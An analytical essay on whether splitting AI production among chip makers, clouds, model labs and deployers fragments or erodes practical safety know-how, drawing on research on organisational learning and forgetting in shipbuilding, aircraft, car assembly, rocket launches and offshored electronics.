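# Practical Safety Knowledge in an AI Supply Chain Split Among Many Firms

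## The layers of AI production and the meaning of tacit safety knowledge

An AI supply chain is the set of firms that together produce an AI system and bring it to users. A hospital that buys software to summarise consultations depends on the developer of that software, the laboratory that trained the language model inside it, the company whose data centre runs the model and the designers of the data centre's chips. Each of them sees the system fail from time to time and learns something from those failures. Some of this knowledge ends up in test suites and manuals, but the rest stays with the people who did the work, as a feel for what usually goes wrong and what to try first.

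Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use in practice but have not written down, and perhaps cannot write down in full. Safety know-how is the tacit knowledge of how a system fails, how to notice a failure and what to do about it. An organisation that builds a whole system can gather this know-how in one place. When a dozen firms share the work, a company that outsources a task also leaves the experience of doing it to the supplier, and no single team encounters all of the failures first-hand.

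### The five layers

The bottom layer is chips, the processors that carry out the arithmetic of training and running a model. Nvidia and AMD design them for general sale, Google and Amazon design their own, and contract manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, make them. Cloud companies fill data centres with chips and rent out the computing power. In an interview for Marketplace's *Regulating the tangled AI supply chain* (2026), David G. Widder, who studies AI supply chains at the University of Texas at Austin, said Google, Microsoft and Amazon together hold about two thirds of the cloud market.

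Pretraining is the first, general training of a model on a very large body of text and other data. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the French company Mistral do it. Fine-tuning is later training that adapts the model to a use. The original developer does much of this, and other firms can do more if they have the model's parameters or access to a fine-tuning service. Deployment, the last layer, means building the model into a product, releasing it to users and monitoring it. OpenAI does this with ChatGPT, and so does a bank that builds a customer-service assistant on another company's model. Some suppliers don't fit neatly into any of the five layers, such as Scale AI and Mercor, which provide data and human labelling for both pretraining and fine-tuning.

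Firms nearer to the chips and the original model are upstream, and firms nearer to the end user are downstream. Under vertical disaggregation, separate firms work at successive layers, while under vertical integration, one firm works at several.

In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) describe early machine learning projects in which one organisation, often one researcher, collected the data, chose the model, trained it and tested it. Data work split off first, through open datasets such as ImageNet and paid labelling services such as Mechanical Turk. Training followed, as researchers learned to adapt existing models to new tasks. After 2022, general-purpose models such as GPT made building on another company's model so much cheaper that many businesses accepted depending on it. Hopkins and colleagues regard this division as a sign of a healthy industry, since it cuts costs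 and lets firms specialise. But they also note that if an upstream firm's model update breaks a downstream product, the downstream firm may be unable to fix the problem itself.

### An industry that is mixed and moving

Google comes closest to full integration. *AI 軍備競賽重心轉移* (林, 2026), a Chinese-language round-up of foreign press reports, describes it as the only company working in all four of hardware, computing, models and applications: it designs Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and puts them into its search engine and office software. But even Google buys Nvidia's chips, and Widder told Marketplace that Google is building TPUs partly because it dislikes depending on Nvidia.

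OpenAI started in the middle of the chain and is moving upstream. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) presented Jalapeño, its first chip for inference, which is the running of a model after training. Engineering samples were already running one of its models in the laboratory, and the company planned a first deployment by the end of the year. When it announced the collaboration, OpenAI (2025) gave as one reason that designing its own chips would let it build into the hardware what it had learned from developing models and products. The company was promoting its own strategy, and the gains it had in mind were mainly speed, cost and reliability. Still, it was claiming that experience at one layer is useful at another, and that a firm working at both can use that experience more easily.

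The chip also shows that integration can create new divisions of work among firms. OpenAI designed the accelerator, Broadcom implements it in silicon and handles the networking, and Celestica supplies the boards and racks. Another company may own the building. According to The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy*, OpenAI was negotiating in December 2026 to install about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips in a data centre that it would lease.

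Anthropic has spread its work over several chip suppliers. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) listed three families of chips on which it trains and runs its Claude models: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's graphics processors. In July AMD announced that Anthropic would deploy up to two gigawatts of its coming processors and was already using an earlier AMD model, which brings the number of designers to at least four. Anthropic says this range lets it match each workload to the most suitable chip and leaves it less exposed to trouble with any one of them. However, its engineers have to learn the quirks of four kinds of machine. In August a spokesperson confirmed that the company also plans to design a chip together with its future models, as SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) reported, and it was recruiting processor designers and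 verification engineers, who check that a design will work.

Downstream, Anthropic sells Claude directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A business that reaches Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, uses Anthropic's model on Amazon's service and cloud, and quite possibly on Amazon's chips, since Amazon says that Bedrock runs most of its inference on Trainium.

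Cursor, a program for writing code with AI help, began at the other end of the chain. Its maker, the American company Anysphere, built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters others can download and run) from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to 林, Anysphere fine-tuned Kimi on data from its users' coding sessions and called the result Composer 2.5. In June 2026 SpaceX, which already owned the AI developer xAI and its Colossus supercomputer, agreed to buy Anysphere for $60 billion in shares. Chips aside, the deal would put an AI product, a model developer and a large computing business under one owner, though the engineers who pretrained Kimi stayed at Moonshot.

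The largest firms are taking on more layers of production while thousands of smaller ones build on what those firms sell, so the industry is not simply fragmenting.

### A map of the firms, and its gaps

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026) is the most extensive attempt to chart these relationships. The researchers searched Google, month by month from November 2022, for pages about the partnerships, investments and other deals of 36 large model providers. A language model read each page twice and recorded every relationship it found between two organisations. The resulting dataset covers over 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 without those that hardly appear.

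Their map includes many companies, but the best-connected tenth account for about 80% of the recorded ties. Concentration is highest in computing hardware, followed by models, and has tended to rise even as new firms arrive. The map also records how many companies a model can pass through. IBM, for example, rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one, so a client's employee may be using a model whose developer is two companies away.

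Cen and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in their data. They used only public documents, nearly all in English, and ran their searches from a single location, San Francisco. Private contracts are therefore absent, and press releases can overstate a deal. About 80% of the ties rest on one document in the month concerned. When the team checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 were right in every field, four had sources they could no longer check and one had the wrong status. They think their choice of starting firms probably matters most, because it biases the map towards the large model providers. This is a problem for studying safety know-how because coverage is likely to be thinnest for the small firms that fine-tune and deploy models, which meet many of the failures.

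The map has another limit that better coverage would not remove. It is good evidence of where the boundaries between firms run, but almost no evidence of what knowledge passes between them. A contract shows that one firm supplies another, but not whether an engineer at the supplier would pick up the phone when the customer's product misbehaves, or what either of them would know if they talked.

### What makes knowledge tacit

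The term goes back to Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from his observation that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face from a crowd of thousands but usually cannot say how. Polanyi's explanation was that they attend *from* many small clues *to* the whole they form, and so do not see the clues themselves clearly. A pianist who starts to concentrate on their fingers stumbles. Polanyi's earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), gives the example of a cyclist who begins to fall and steers into the fall. For a given angle of imbalance, the curvature of the cyclist's path must vary with the inverse square of the speed. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and telling it to a beginner does not keep the beginner upright.

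Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, thought that the word had come to cover too many things. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) Collins sorted them by the reason why the knowledge stays unspoken:

- **Relational** tacit knowledge could be written down, but nobody has done it. The holder may want to keep a secret, may assume that everyone knows already, or may not realise that a habit matters.
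- **Somatic** tacit knowledge sits in the trained body and brain, as in riding a bicycle. Scientists may be able to describe it in full, yet reading the description does not give anyone the skill.
- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and a person acquires it by living or working among its members. Riding a bicycle in city traffic is Collins's example, because the rider has to grasp what other road users expect, and this differs from city to city.

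Collins first encountered this problem while studying laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser in the early 1970s. Collins found none that had succeeded using written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had a working laser. Some of the knowledge they gained this way was a clear case of relational knowledge, because builders copied details of a layout before anyone understood why they mattered.

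In a supply chain, one firm can get relational knowledge from another by asking the right question, if the other firm is willing and free to answer. A contract cannot transfer a trained eye, or judgement that takes years of working with the right colleagues to form.

Most real know-how mixes several kinds of knowledge, as monitoring a pretraining run shows. While a model trains, engineers watch a curve of its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. The curve falls steeply, then flattens, and occasionally jumps. An engineer who has watched many runs may judge that a jump will settle by itself, or may distrust a curve that is still falling because its shape looks wrong. The engineer can explain these judgments with a few rules of thumb, but a colleague who applies only those rules will misjudge many runs. Part of this know-how is merely unrecorded. For example, two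 people may remember that a similar jump last spring came from a block of duplicated data, and either could easily write that down. Engineers learn to recognize suspicious shapes by looking at curves. The sense of when a run is bad enough to stop, given the money already spent and the other teams waiting for the model, belongs to the group, and newcomers learn it by being present when the group makes such decisions. A fault that everyone misses may stay in the model until a user encounters it.

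### Atrophy and fragmentation

Division of labour can damage this kind of know-how in two ways. One is atrophy, in which a firm loses know-how because it has stopped doing the work that produced it. Suppose a laboratory stops pretraining its own models and licenses one instead. Its engineers no longer watch loss curves, the best of them leave for places where they can, and after some years nobody there can tell a bad training run from a good one.

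Fragmentation means that the know-how still exists but is split among firms, and nobody puts it together. For example, the hospital's software might begin to leave drug doses out of its summaries. The doctors have noticed that this happens after long consultations, the software developer knows that it changed its fine-tuning data in March, and the laboratory knows that its latest model treats long inputs differently. The failure stays unexplained because nobody combines these facts.

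One way to tell fragmentation from atrophy is to imagine all these people in one room. If the know-how is only fragmented, they can probably work out the answer quickly. If it has atrophied and no other firm has kept it, nobody in the room will recognise the problem. Fragmentation calls for reporting channels and for contracts that let engineers talk to each other. These do little against atrophy, because someone has to do the work again or hire people who still do it.

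Real cases will be less clear-cut. One firm's know-how may atrophy while its supplier learns, in which case the industry as a whole loses nothing and the buyer loses only its ability to judge what it buys. Some know-how may also never form, because no firm sees both a fault and its effect. Hopkins and colleagues give an abstract example of how this could happen. They draw the supply chain as a graph, with arrows from each dataset or model to whatever developers made from it, and assume that a firm knows the graph only up to a certain number of steps upstream. Any interaction between components further up is then hidden from the firm. Suppose a firm fine-tunes a purchased model on a purchased dataset without knowing that both draw on the same source. The finished model may be overconfident on the material they share, and the firm has no reason to look for the problem there. It is also hard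 to trace the problem back from the finished model, because training blends the effects of everything that went into it.

The question is which firms learn through practice how AI systems fail, and whether their know-how weakens or fragments when they divide the work. Much of the measured evidence on how dividing work affects know-how comes from factories that moved abroad or passed to contractors. Those factories made other products, so any conclusion about AI drawn from them is an inference.

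## How experience of failure becomes know-how, and how it fades

A failure adds to an organisation's know-how only if somebody notices it, looks for the cause, tries a remedy and checks whether it worked. This often doesn't happen. If a customer-service assistant quotes the wrong refund period, the company learns nothing if the caller never complains, and little more if an employee corrects the mistake without reporting it.

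Staff leave many failures unreported, partly because they fear blame. Executives interviewed by Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard Business School, usually said that 2 to 5% of the failures in their firms deserved blame, but that 70 to 90% were treated as blameworthy. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, which quotes these interviews, also cites fieldwork by Anita Tucker and Edmondson, who found that hospitals were not learning from the problems their nurses ran into every day.

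Economists use the term "learning by doing" for the improvement that comes from repeating a task, and they have measured it in factories since the 1930s. They agree much less about how quickly it fades.

### A stock that fills and drains

One equation describes both the learning and the forgetting:

K(t+1) = λK(t) + q(t)

Here K(t) is a firm's stock of know-how at the start of month t, q(t) is the number of failures its staff handle during that month, and λ is the share of that stock the firm retains from one month to the next. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) introduced an equation of this kind to study wartime shipyards, with q(t) as the number of ships finished. Replacing ships with failures is an analogy, and it assumes that every failure is equally instructive, which is plainly false. But it makes the effect of dividing the work easy to calculate.

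The numbers in this example are invented. A company fine-tunes the model behind its own customer-service assistant. Its engineers handle 40 failures a month (q = 40), and the company retains 90% of its stock of know-how each month (λ = 0.9). The stock grows until the monthly loss equals the monthly gain, at q/(1 − λ) = 40/0.1 = 400.

Now the company hands the fine-tuning to a supplier, and 34 of the 40 monthly failures occur there instead. The company's engineers still see six, perhaps those that arise in the product's interface. Their stock falls towards 6/0.1 = 60. After t months it is 60 + 340 × 0.9^t, or about 156 after a year. So most of the loss comes in the first year, when the engineers still remember running the old process and may feel fully able to judge it.

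Meanwhile the supplier, if it is new to this work, builds up a stock of 244 in a year and approaches 340 in the long run. The two stocks always add up to 400, so the industry as a whole loses nothing. But the company that answers to the customers eventually has only 15% of its original know-how for judging the supplier's work.

### One supplier, many clients

Suppose the supplier takes on five such clients. It then handles 170 failures a month, and its stock rises towards 1,700. Each client has a stock of 60, so the total is 2,000, the same as when each client did its own fine-tuning. But one team now has more than four times as much as any client ever had. The total grows if the supplier also forgets more slowly, for instance because steady work lets it keep its specialists. With λ = 0.95, the supplier's stock would approach 3,400.

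A supplier with many clients has its greatest advantage with rare failures. Suppose a fault occurs at each client once every five years. At λ = 0.9, a client retains less than 0.2% of what it learned from one occurrence by the time of the next. A supplier with five clients sees the fault about once a year and still retains 28% of what it learned from the last one. It may also recognise a pattern in faults that each client would have dismissed as a glitch.

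Rocket launch firms pooled their experience in the 2006 merger that created United Launch Alliance and left the American government with a single main supplier. *Competition, Procurement and Learning-By-Doing in the Space Launch Industry*, a 2026 working paper, includes learning gains among the merger's possible benefits.

The equation leaves out failures that only someone who knows both sides of the split can diagnose. The missing drug doses in the hospital's summaries were one example, and Fiat had a similar difficulty after outsourcing much of its component engineering. When one firm does everything, an engineer who knows the product can walk over to the people who trained the model. After the split, such a failure may reach the supplier as a complaint without context, and the supplier may close it with a workaround that teaches nobody anything. If 10 of the 34 failures that moved to the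 supplier were like this, the supplier's stock would approach 240 instead of 340, and the two firms together would have 300 where one firm used to have 400. The split would then have destroyed know-how even though both firms are busy and neither forgets any faster than before.

### Aircraft that became harder to build

The best evidence that a firm can lose know-how comes from Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar airliner. Lockheed built 250 TriStars between 1970 and 1984 and recorded the direct labour that went into each. Benkard analysed 238 of them in *Learning and Forgetting*. Aircraft engineers had long expected labour per plane to fall by about 20% with every doubling of the number built. At first, labour on the TriStar fell even faster. Plane 112 took 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first had taken. After that the hours per plane rose, even though Lockheed's experience,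 measured by the number of planes built, was still growing.

Lockheed's output had swung between 4 and 42 planes a year, and Benkard suspected that the company lost know-how in the years when it built few. Adding forgetting to the learning curve cut the variation it left unexplained by more than three quarters. By the best estimate, Lockheed retained 96% of its experience from month to month, or 61% over a year. Benkard had no direct record of what individual workers knew, but the company's union contract may explain the loss. Senior workers could claim better jobs when they opened up, and in a layoff they could displace junior colleagues. One vacancy could cause as many as ten people to change jobs, and each then had to learn a new task.

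Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that such estimates are too high because researchers outside the firm lack data on other things that raise costs. They looked at strikes, when the usual workers stop practising. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Is Forgetting a Problem*, costs on the L-1011 and MD-80 airliners rose slightly around a strike and soon returned to normal. Supervisors and managers had stood in on the production line, which kept some of the knowledge in use. This is a fair objection to high estimates of forgetting among workers, but it is weaker evidence about outsourcing, where the work doesn't come back after a few months and the supervisors lose contact with it too.

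Benkard also measured how much experience carries over from one product to a similar one. In 1978 Lockheed began building a shorter version of the TriStar alongside the older versions in the same plants. Only about 70% of the experience carried over, and the first of the new planes needed roughly 25% more labour than an old one would have.

The figure of 1,700 for the supplier with five clients is right only if a lesson from one client is fully useful to the others. If 70% carries over, the know-how the supplier can bring to any one client is 340 + 0.7 × 1,360, or about 1,290. If nothing carries over, it is 340, which is less than the client had when it did the work itself. A supplier that fine-tunes assistants for several banks is probably closer to the 70% case than one that fine-tunes them for a bank, a hospital and a game studio.

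### The Liberty ships

American shipyards built many Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo vessel, during the Second World War. Argote, Beckman and Epple used output records to estimate how quickly the yards lost know-how. The scholar César Hidalgo, in a passage kingcnut quotes in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, gives their estimate as 15 to 25% a month. At that rate, a yard that stopped building would have between 3 and 14% of its know-how left after a year. Argote, Beckman and Epple also found that yards that opened later started out more productive, but that once a yard was running, it gained nothing visible from the experience of the others.

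*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used new data from primary records in the National Archives to allow for changes in what each yard was building. A yard that switches to a more difficult vessel needs more labour, and an analysis that ignores the switch will count the extra hours as forgetting. Thompson's estimates were much lower than the earlier ones, at 3 to 6% a month according to Hidalgo, and the true rate "may well be zero". Both studies covered the same yards and ships, so the gap shows how much an estimate of forgetting depends on what else the researcher can control for.

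Calship, one of the largest yards, recorded impressive gains in output per worker. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (1997) linked these gains to more machinery and to a fall in quality, measured by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten its crew. So a yard could seem to learn quickly while its ships became more dangerous. The same caution applies to Benkard's study of the TriStar, which measured hours of labour and not Lockheed's understanding of how a plane could fail.

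### Where a car plant kept its knowledge

Defects are a closer measure of safety know-how than hours are. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) tracked about 190,000 cars through an assembly plant during one model year. Much of the work was new to everybody, because the car had just had a major redesign and the plant had switched to a new system of team production. Software logged the problems that arose in several hundred operations on each car. The average fell from about 70 defects per car to 20 in eight weeks, then slowly to about 10. Defects roughly halved each time the number of cars built increased tenfold. Inspectors also examined 15 to 20 finished cars a day, and the most serious faults they recorded, such as headlights that would not come on, became rare fastest. This suggests that the plant tackled the dangerous problems first.

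Seven weeks into production, the plant added a second shift, whose workers had spent one week watching the first. From the beginning, the new shift had slightly fewer defects per car than the experienced one. If the know-how had been in the heads of the first shift, the newcomers should have started with about 70 defects per car. The stations with the most defects by day also tended to have the most at night, when different people worked there. Levitt and colleagues estimated that keeping absenteeism low all year would have reduced defects by only about 1%.

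Levitt and colleagues concluded that most of the learning was held in the plant's equipment and ways of organising work. The version of the study they published in 2013 adds that workers were still an important channel for this learning. For example, a worker might notice that a part kept slipping, and an engineer might then change the fixture that held it. The next shift would then avoid the defect without knowing it had existed.

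Know-how built into tools and routines survives when people leave, but a firm that outsources loses it if it hands those tools and routines over. In AI the nearest equivalents are probably test suites, data filters and monitoring software. A company that gives up fine-tuning may lose much of what it knew even if it keeps its engineers, because that knowledge was in software they no longer run. This is an inference from findings about an assembly line, and it will be weaker for work that depends more on judgement, such as deciding whether a strange answer is a fluke.

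The plant's learning also had limits. When it began building a second variant of the car, defects on that variant started high and took four weeks to fall to the first variant's level. A third variant still had about twice as many defects as the others at the end of the year. The best estimate of forgetting was a loss of 3 to 7% of the plant's knowledge a week, which is fast, but including forgetting in the analysis barely improved its fit to the data.

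If the learning curve from this plant also applied to the supplier with 1,700 units of know-how, a stock 4.25 times as large would reduce defects by only about 35%. On the same curve, a client whose stock had fallen from 400 to 60 would have about 77% more defects if it took the work back.

### What rocket launchers learned from failure

Organizations may learn more from failure than from success. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of insulating foam during launch but returned safely, and NASA investigated very little. The next year the same kind of accident destroyed Columbia and killed its crew of seven. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

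*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) covers more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had suffered failures were less likely to fail later. According to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business, after a year the organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from a failure but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. One likely reason is that a failure leads to an inquiry, which leaves written findings and changed procedures. Near misses and small failures taught the organisations little.

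That last result is a concern for AI, where many failures are small, such as a wrong dose that a doctor catches or a bad line of code that a test rejects. Few companies will hold an inquiry into failures like these. If the rocket finding carries over to AI, a company may learn far less from the 40 failures a month in the worked example than it would from 40 large ones.

However, the 89% figure deserves little weight. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists Madsen and Desai's study among several that estimate the chance of failure from two running totals, past successes and past failures. The paper tests this method on random data, in which each of 1,000 attempts has the same 1% chance of failure and nobody learns anything. In most of the simulations, the method still produces statistically significant "learning from failure".

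Cutting such a series after each failure shows why. Every piece except perhaps the last is a run of successes ending in one failure, so within a piece the failure always comes when the count of successes is highest. The calculation therefore links more successes with higher risk and, to balance this, more failures with lower risk.

The same paper also examines American liver transplants. With the usual method, past deaths appeared to make a hospital safer, but the effect was only half as large as the one the same method produced in random data. A better test compared each operation with the one before it at the same hospital. If the previous patient had died within a day, the next patient's risk of dying that soon was roughly 70% higher, though the estimate is imprecise. This test can't detect lessons that take months to work out, as those of the Columbia inquiry did, and the paper does not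 claim to refute the individual studies, which used various controls. But it removes much of the statistical support for the idea that organisations reliably learn from their failures.

### How fast an outsourcing firm would forget

The studies give very different values for λ. The table uses each value for the company that hands over 34 of its 40 monthly failures, with weekly and yearly rates converted to monthly ones.

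| Study | Share retained each month | Company's stock after a year, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, Argote, Beckman and Epple | 75–85% | 18–27% |
| Car plant, Levitt and colleagues | 72–86% | 17–28% |
| TriStar, Benkard | 96% | 67% |
| Liberty ships, Thompson, as Hidalgo reports the rates | 94–97% | 55–74% |
| Rockets, successes, Madsen and Desai | 91% | 44% |
| Rockets, failures, Madsen and Desai | 99% | 91% |

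The rate of forgetting decides how long the company has before its judgement becomes unreliable. Any steady loss, however slow, eventually reduces the company's stock of know-how to the same level, 6/40, or 15%, of what it was. The old know-how stays for good only if λ is exactly 1, a possibility that Thompson's work leaves open for the shipyards.

Know-how can go out of date even when a firm retains it. Some of Lockheed's experience building the TriStar did not apply to a new version of the plane, which set the company back in addition to whatever it was forgetting. AI developers replace their models far more often than Lockheed changed its fuselage. If 70% of a firm's know-how carried over from each model to the next, two new models in a year would leave it with 49% of what it started with, even if nobody left or forgot anything. The 70% figure comes from aircraft assembly and could be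 well off for language models. But some of what engineers know about one model's failures will surely not apply to its successor, and a company that no longer does the fine-tuning has few chances to learn how the new model fails.

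## Whether firms that move production away lose know-how

Lockheed lost know-how in the years when it built few planes, and a firm that stops making its products altogether should lose more. *Restoring American Competitiveness* (Pisano and Shih, 2009), an influential paper from Harvard Business School, argues that the firm's neighbours lose know-how too. The paper is about American manufacturers that had handed production to contractors in Asia.

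### The industrial commons

The argument starts with process engineers, who work out how to make a product reliably and at an acceptable cost. They learn from daily contact with the factory, so Pisano and Shih think their expertise cannot last once the factory has gone. The company then struggles to research new production methods. In most high-tech industries, new products and production methods develop together, so the company eventually cannot develop new products either.

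When one company saves money by outsourcing, its rivals come under pressure to do the same. As jobs disappear, experienced people leave the region or the trade, and students choose other subjects. Suppliers of tools and materials lose their customers and follow the factories abroad. Pisano and Shih describe this as a shrinking of the "industrial commons". The term, borrowed from the pasture that villagers once shared, refers to the research, engineering and manufacturing skills that all the firms in an industry draw on and none of them owns. A company deciding whether to outsource has little reason to count the loss of these skills, because most of it falls on others.

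The claim about process engineers matters most for safety know-how, since they are the people who find out why a batch went wrong.

Pisano and Shih have evidence for part of this. They cite research by their colleague Lee Fleming showing that inventors exchange knowledge mainly with others nearby, and studies showing that know-how moves between companies mostly when people change jobs, usually without leaving the area. They rely on examples for the chain of losses itself. In the late 1980s American computer makers began to pay contractors in South Korea, Taiwan and China to assemble circuit boards. Margins were thin, so the contractors looked for better-paid work. They began assembling whole machines, then managing the supply chain, then doing detailed engineering, and by 2009 they were designing and building almost every Windows laptop. In another example, American firms had stopped making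 rechargeable batteries when consumer electronics moved to Asia, so General Motors had to go to South Korea for the battery of its electric car, the Chevrolet Volt.

These stories make the argument plausible, but Pisano and Shih chose them because something had gone wrong. A test would also need companies that outsourced production and kept their abilities. They mentioned one, Apple, which stayed deeply involved in choosing components and designing its machines, but doubted that it could keep this up. In the laptop story, the American firms lost know-how that the Taiwanese contractors had gained, so the industry as a whole may have lost none.

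Pisano and Shih (2012) narrowed the claim in *Does America Really Need Manufacturing?* They held that the harm depends on how much the production process still has to develop and on modularity, which here means whether designers can work from written rules without understanding the factory. Chip designers such as Qualcomm have such rules for many of their products, so leaving production to TSMC makes sense. In 2009 Pisano and Shih had listed chips of this kind among the products that America could no longer make. So by their account, a country can lose the factories and still keep a thriving design industry.

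Biotechnology is at the other extreme, because a small change in the process can alter the drug. Pisano and Shih describe a biotech company that hardly consulted its own process scientists before moving production to an experienced contractor halfway around the world. The contractor had trouble increasing output, the product ran short, the biotech company's share price fell, and another company eventually bought it. Modularity can also disappear. Boeing had divided the work on its aluminium airliners among other firms for decades, but its old design rules did not fully predict how stress would travel through the carbon-fibre 787.

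By these criteria, the boundary between chip design and manufacturing is one of the safer ones in AI production. The boundary between pretraining and fine-tuning looks much riskier, because training methods are still changing quickly and a small change in the data can alter a model's behaviour in ways nobody predicted. This is only an analogy with factories, and Pisano and Shih warn that even for factories no formula can replace judgement.

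### Two ways to make a laser

Optoelectronic devices convert electrical signals to light and back, and telecoms companies use them to send data through optical fibre. When the telecoms boom collapsed in 2000, American manufacturers of these devices had to cut costs. They could adopt a new design that put a laser and its modulator, which encodes data in the beam, on a single chip. Or they could keep the older design, with two chips in one package, and make it in East Asia.

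Fuchs and Kirchain (2007), in *Changing Paths*, calculated the cost of each choice. They collected data from manufacturers on each production step, including wages, breakdowns and the share of devices that worked, and built a model of a typical factory making 30,000 devices a year. The table compares the cost per device with the cost of about $660 for the older design made in the United States.

| | Made in the United States | Made in East Asia |
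|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate chips | – | $193 less |
| New design, single chip | $92 less | $276 less, if as many devices worked as in the United States |

The new design was cheaper to make in an American factory, but the older design cost $101 less when made in East Asia, so the new one no longer made financial sense for a company under pressure to save money. To compete from the United States at every scale of production, manufacturers would have had to raise the share of working devices from 2.3% to about 3.3%. Fuchs and Kirchain reported in *Design for Location* that seven of the eight manufacturers with American headquarters moved production abroad and made the older design there.

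Wages alone cannot explain this, because the cheapest option in the table is the new design made in East Asia. Engineers told Fuchs and Kirchain that nobody could yet make it there. Even at home, firms could go days without making a single good device. Engineers could test many of the device's functions only after final assembly, so they often did not know which step had caused a failure. Designers, production engineers and test engineers went onto the factory floor several times a day to find the cause.

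The older skills were hard to move too. Workers aligned lasers and lenses partly by hand. One firm sent a whole team of them to its new Asian plant for two weeks to teach their techniques, but this didn't work. Simpler products were easier to move. One firm needed six months to requalify a product after moving it, but then matched or beat its previous results.

The two explanations for declining research, lost ability and changed incentives, are hard to separate. The new design became unprofitable partly because the know-how to make it did not transfer when production moved. That know-how was largely about recognising faults with hidden causes and tracing them to the steps that produced them. Engineers who train AI models have a similar difficulty, since some faults appear only in the finished model. If they too need to be close to the work to trace such faults, a company that buys its models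 will have trouble learning to do so from documents. It is uncertain how far this comparison holds, because an AI engineer can inspect a training run from another continent, which a laser designer could not do with a production line.

The cost figures are uncertain because no American or European firm was yet making this laser and modulator in developing East Asia. Fuchs and Kirchain assumed that wages, shifts and stoppages would differ as they did at assembly plants. They used an average wage of $2.60 an hour in developing East Asia and $15 in the United States. The claim that the new design could not be made in East Asia is based on engineers' expectations, since nobody had tried to make it there.

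The industry was also unusual. Fuchs (*Global Manufacturing and the Future of Technology*, 2017) calls it "extremely constrained" because its market was so small that a company could afford only one factory. Car-body makers can run plants in several regions and have less trouble separating design from manufacturing (Carnegie Mellon University, *Carnegie Mellon's Erica Fuchs Discusses How Global Redistribution of Manufacturing Is Changing*, 2014). In AI, the constraint probably varies by layer of the supply chain. Few companies that rent a model could afford to pretrain one just to keep their engineers in practice, but many could afford some fine-tuning.

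### Where the inventors went

Yang, Nugent and Fuchs (2016), in *Gains from others' losses*, followed the 28 leading American makers of these components and the inventors who had patented there. Firms that moved production abroad patented less in the emerging technology and more in everything else. Most of the inventors left for companies outside the industry and stopped working on the technology. An important minority joined a single firm that had kept production in the United States and came to dominate the field.

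*Manufacturing Location & Technology Changes*, a presentation by Fuchs, Combemale and Whitefoot, includes some of the inventors' own accounts. One was glad to find any job and joined a computing company, in a group that worked on raising the share of good products. Another recalled that their employer had offered jobs at headquarters, but that nobody took them because their families were settled and the work was unrelated to what they had done before.

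This is good evidence that know-how left the firms that moved production, because the people who held it had left. It is weaker evidence that the move was the cause, because Yang and colleagues report an association, and the collapse of the telecoms market would have ended some of this research anyway. One firm also picked up what others had let go, so the commons did not shrink for everyone, although Pisano and Shih's argument predicts that it would.

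If an AI laboratory gives up pretraining, the effect on the industry will likewise depend on where its engineers go. They now have many more potential employers than laser designers had after the crash, so more of them would probably continue the work elsewhere, though the laboratory would still lose them.

### Taiwan opens the door to China

The laser makers chose for themselves whether to move, so a change in Taiwanese law offers a better test. Taiwan's government had long restricted what the country's companies could make in China. In November 2001 a new president, whose election had surprised most observers, lifted the ban on 122 product types, including laptops, mobile phones and optical drives. Other products stayed banned, and some had never been banned.

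Branstetter, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Does Offshoring Production Reduce Innovation*, used this change to study how offshoring, the transfer of production abroad, affects research. The later journal version covers 484 electronics firms and 181 product categories, 19 of them affected by the new rules. The researchers measured offshoring by the exports of each firm's Chinese subsidiaries and innovation by the firm's American patents, which they linked to products through keywords in the patent texts.

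Branstetter and colleagues found that when firms offshored a product more, they patented less in the related technology. They used instrumental variables to isolate the offshoring caused by the rule change, because a firm with a successful product tends both to expand production abroad and to do more research on it. Without this correction, firms that offshored more also patented slightly more, though the difference was not significant. With it, each 1% increase in offshoring led a firm to add 0.40 to 0.47% fewer patents in that technology than it otherwise would have, depending on which year between 2003 and 2011 the comparison ended. They describe this as a fall of 40 to 47% when offshoring doubles, but compounding the same coefficients gives 24 to 28%, which is still a large effect.

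They then separated product patents from process patents, which cover ways of making things. Over the period to 2007, the coefficient was −0.416 for product patents and −0.141 for process patents, and only the fall in product patents was statistically significant. The firms also patented more in technologically similar categories that the new rules had not affected, and this increase was clearest for product patents. Managers described the same shift in interviews, and one compared the company's Chinese factory to a chicken that it had to feed with new products from Taiwan.

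Branstetter and colleagues think the firms' incentives changed but their ability to innovate stayed largely intact. If distance from the factory destroys know-how, process engineering should suffer first, as Pisano and Shih's argument implies, and process patents should fall most. The opposite happened, which cheaper production can explain. A laptop maker that can cut its prices by moving to China has less need to attract customers with a better laptop, so it does less product research. It still has to adapt its methods to the new factory, so process research continues. It can also move the engineers it no longer needs for laptops to other products.

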